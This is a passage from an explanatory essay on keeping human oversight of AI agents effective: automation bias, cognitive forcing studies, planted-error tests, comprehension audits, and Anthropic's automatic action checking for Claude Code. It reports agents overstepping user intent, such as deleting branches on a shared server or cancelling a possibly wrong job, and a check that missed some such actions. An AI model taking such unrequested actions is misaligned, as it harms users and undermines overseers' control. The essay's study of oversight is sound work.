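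His alternative, institutional oversight, also relies on human overseers, the officials who review proposed systems. A committee that approves 50 applications a year without incident may come to read the next one less carefully, so somebody needs to check that its oversight works too. But a committee has the advantage of time, since it can spend three months on a single system, while a Polish clerk had to judge many cases in a working day.

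The objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that accept a person's presence as proof of oversight, and much less to rules that require evidence of which errors that person would catch. Mitchell and colleagues find that existing frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision, so many rules may still treat presence as enough.

### Whose control becomes nominal

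The fourth premise of the argument about lost control was that an overseer who would miss important errors has only nominal control, which is true of an individual overseer. She has no virtual control over an error she wouldn't notice, and she fails at least one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The premise doesn't depend on how often she intervenes, so a clerk who made no corrections all year could still be in control.

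But she can have only nominal control over some kinds of error while still controlling others. If she ignores stationery bills but examines every change of bank details, she has given up control only where it hardly matters.

The premise also concerns the overseer, while the conclusion is that people in general lose control. That follows only if nobody else would find the error in time. Suppose the clerk misses 85 wrong codes in a month. If an accountant finds and corrects the serious ones before the books close, the company still controls its accounts, although the clerk's approval contributed little. If the accountant relies on the clerk's approval and doesn't check either, the company has no control over those errors, even though two people are formally in charge.

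## Ways to keep human intervention effective

If a company finds that its clerk would miss serious errors, it can try to help her catch more of them, or it can stop relying on her for those errors and use her judgement elsewhere. To help her catch more, a remedy must raise her catch rate, h, without leading her to spoil many more correct drafts. Some remedies make her click, type or pause more often without raising h.

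### Handing the task back for a while

People lose track of an automated task partly because they no longer do it, so one remedy is to return it to them occasionally. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation much like the one from 1993. Participants flew three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants left it automated throughout.

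All the groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups that had periods of manual control caught significantly more. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from renewed familiarity with the engines and how much from a change of activity.

The person loses the automation's help during the manual period. Coding 50 invoices a month by hand, at six minutes each, would take the clerk five hours. Her manager could reduce this time by asking for manual coding only after she has missed several seeded errors, much as poor monitoring triggered manual periods in the experiment.

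### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a system's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

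In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The three designs worked about equally well. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
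| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people did much better still on those meals without AI. Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those meals from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing makes people rely less on correct advice. Forcing would suit the clerk's changed bank details better than her stationery bills, because a missed error in bank details does far more harm than a needless query.

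People tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best overall replacement more often with forcing designs (11% compared with 2%), while others showed no clear gain on that measure. Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

Asking people to make their own judgment before they see an AI's may protect that first judgment more than their final one. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right,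 compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer at this step, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the clerk's code differs from the assistant's, the company might therefore do better to send the bill to a colleague than to ask her to decide with the assistant's code on the screen.

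Later results are mixed:

- In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), writing their own response first did not protect people from the AI's invented content. They relied on the AI more when they didn't have to do this, perhaps to make up for the extra effort.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.
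- *Who Does What* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors.

A gentler design gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions made people less likely to accept wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions worked even better.

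That result makes sense if the main obstacle is the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. The clerk could quickly compare the code with a highlighted line on the courier's bill reading "delivery to customer", but a paragraph about why the assistant chose the code would take longer to check.

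### Planted errors and attention reminders

Airports have long planted false threats in routine baggage screening. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. A message then tells the screener that the threat was false, or that they missed one. The airport can measure how often screeners catch the planted threats, and screeners get practice and feedback on threats so rare that most screeners may never see a real bomb.

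Seeded errors could do the same for the clerk if she learned her results. Two experiments described earlier support this idea indirectly. In one, people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. In the other, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their results from the first half of the study, though they may simply have improved with practice.

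Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The choice should depend on why the reviewer missed it, since a break might help a tired clerk but not one who has forgotten the tax rules. Planting errors also takes work, and an airport has to resolve each false alarm while passengers wait.

Attention reminders require fewer resources, but people can satisfy them without paying attention. The Tesla drivers described earlier became quicker to nudge the wheel in response to the car's reminders, but they also began looking away from the road more often.

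If a message asks a clerk "Have you checked this invoice?", she could click "yes" without opening it. Asking her to type the total from the original invoice would at least make her open it. But she could copy the total correctly and still miss a wrong tax code, so the question needs to be about whatever is most likely to be wrong.

### Fewer questions, asked about plans

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so slowing down each decision would soon become unbearable. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do alone, and having it finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together. In the case of the 40 early payments, one request to approve £80,000 of payments before payday would reveal a problem that 40 separate requests had hidden.

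Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, but a plan doesn't specify everything the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated plans as accurate guides to the agent's actions. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed branches to delete, including some on the shared server, and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan that read "delete old branches" would not have shown that the agent was including branches on the server.

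People may need help to examine plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained one planted error each. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

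People who identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than those who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. They also changed their ratings of the output more often than people who answered no questions. But in a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of correctly judging whether there was an error were less than half those of people who answered no questions. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, so the study doesn't show that the questions helped anyone find errors. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although those questions did no better.

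An agent could instead ask only when it is unsure. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. If the agent had asked which job to cancel, the user could easily have answered.

Having the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain directs the person's attention to where her knowledge is most useful, but this works only if the agent can detect when it is uncertain. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, but that doesn't show that it asks about the right things. When an agent is confident but wrong, it doesn't ask. Displaying uncertainty may also be less effective than stopping to ask. Buçinca and colleagues tested one design that showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with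 an ordinary explanation.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing how well staff understand their work, rather than testing the work itself, at AI companies whose agents write most of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and study it before telling anyone responsible for it. They would then call those people to a meeting at short notice and ask them to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it fails.

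The people questioned could use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect of the work. Nobody would have to explain an AI model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The auditors would look for evidence that the understanding existed when the team approved the work, so cramming before the audit shouldn't count.

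After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody understood it. A team with repeated failures would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

The company could audit a random sample of the work. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5% of it, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

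Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level. For changes that used AI, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of that level. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on almost three times as much code, comments per line would fall by about this much. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever while giving each line much less attention.

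Nobody has piloted the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues support the idea with a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits would be expensive because they need expert auditors with months of access to a company. Auditors paid by the company may also hesitate to fail it.

Understanding the work also doesn't guarantee attention to it. The clerk could explain why courier bills belong under cost of sales and still have approved 17 of them unread. An audit would test whether she could recognise an error (d) more directly than whether she had looked (l).

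### Automatic checking as the default

Anthropic has instead moved to stop asking people about most actions. On 14 August 2026 it began making automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand.

Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. A separate AI model checks the rest. It first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then re-examines anything it would have blocked. If it still blocks the action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

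In an early test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

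Anthropic's case for the new default rests partly on the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most of the planted commands, and partly on the real sessions described earlier. In those sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting records from a live database. Sessions with automatic checking had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

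The company's safety systems had already flagged all these sessions, which came from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and the comparison depends on that number. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious unrequested harm occurs in 63 of each. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. If the systems flag automatic sessions less readily than manual ones, the real advantage of automatic checking is larger than it looks.

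Users had also chosen their mode. Anthropic had warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work, where a mistake was more likely to reach level 7, under manual approval.

Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also never have reached a person. Many users had written rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt, and automatic checking suspends the broadest of these rules. Part of its advantage may therefore come from checking commands that previously ran without review. That improves safety, but it is little evidence of how well people judge the requests they do see. Anthropic could separate these explanations by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions.

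Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, as Anthropic advises, could still prevent harm because the automated check misses some dangerous actions. If the check stops 83 of 100 dangerous actions and a reviewer catches half of the remaining 17, the reviewer prevents eight or nine more.

But the advice assumes she knows which changes are high-stakes before anything goes wrong, and that she can still judge them after months of leaving everything else to the check. The evidence for the new default doesn't test either assumption.

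### Designing agents around the overseer

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues observe that people stop reading repeated requests. They conclude that developers should design agents around the overseer's attention and skill, and treat both as seriously as the agent's own abilities. Their proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a decision before seeing the agent's; asking what evidence would change it | Forcing experiments, with mixed results |
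| Decision design | Limits on what the agent does alone; review in batches; machine checks where no judgement is needed | Human-factors research |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and overrides; planting errors | Studies of time pressure and alert fatigue; some measures are new and untested |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in judging its output | Research on fading skills |
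| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | The 1996 flight simulation, among others |
| Role design | Overseers who don't gain from approval; no targets for volume | Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight |

Many of these measures, such as scheduled breaks, have an advantage over a warning to be careful because they don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. Role design also addresses incentives, which the other measures don't. If the clerk's bonus depends on clearing the queue by five o'clock, she has a reason to approve quickly however well the screen is designed.

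The evidence that training helps is weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Regular work without AI may preserve a clerk's ability to recognise a wrong tax code, but it won't necessarily make her look for one.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance. A measure may also become unreliable once people know they are judged by it. If a manager rewards long review times, for example, a clerk can leave a draft open without reading it.

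They also respond to the earlier suggestion that people will adapt to agents, arguing that agents' abilities may be advancing too fast for people to keep up. They partly accept the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but argue that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers them. Buçinca and colleagues' results support this argument, since people given advice with explanations did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people given no advice. Better tools also can't solve the problem of shifts that are too long.

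Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that well-aligned systems, meaning ones that reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that a flexible agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Training on users' approval may not remove those failures if users approve without checking.

Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their proposals, as a supplement to human review, and Anthropic keeps human review for high-stakes changes. They disagree only about the many lower-stakes decisions. Because people have a poor record on routine prompts, Anthropic concludes that most of the prompts should be removed, while Mitchell and colleagues want to change the conditions in which people answer them.

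Anthropic has the better evidence on routine single actions. It measured how many dangerous commands people and the check each stopped, and the check stopped far more. Nobody has shown that friction, breaks or rotation would close such a large gap, and applying them to hundreds of prompts a day would use up attention that people need for reviewing plans. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument about the decisions that people still make. Anthropic's figures cover single sessions, so they can't show whether people who seldom review anything will still be good at it in two years.

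### More errors caught, more activity or a different job

| Remedy | Effect on human intervention |
|---|---|
| Periods of manual work | Raised the catch rate in a simulation |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Raised the catch rate in some experiments, but also led people to reject good advice |
| Planted errors with feedback | Measure the catch rate and may raise it |
| Attention reminders | Raised activity, while drivers looked away more |
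| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Raised activity, with no clear gain in errors found |
| Approval of plans and batches | Moves judgement from single steps to goals and totals |
| Agents that ask when unsure | Moves judgement to the cases the agent finds doubtful |
| Automatic checking | Stops more dangerous actions and moves judgement to exceptions and high-stakes changes |
| Comprehension audits | Would move the test from the work to the people who approved it; untried |

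Directing a person's judgement to selected cases can use her time better than trying to make her attentive to everything again. Reading all 1,000 drafts at four minutes each would take the clerk about 67 hours a month. Checking the ten with changed bank details takes 40 minutes, and coding 50 others by hand takes five hours. If software also holds back likely duplicates, she has time to read them properly, along with a random sample of unflagged drafts.
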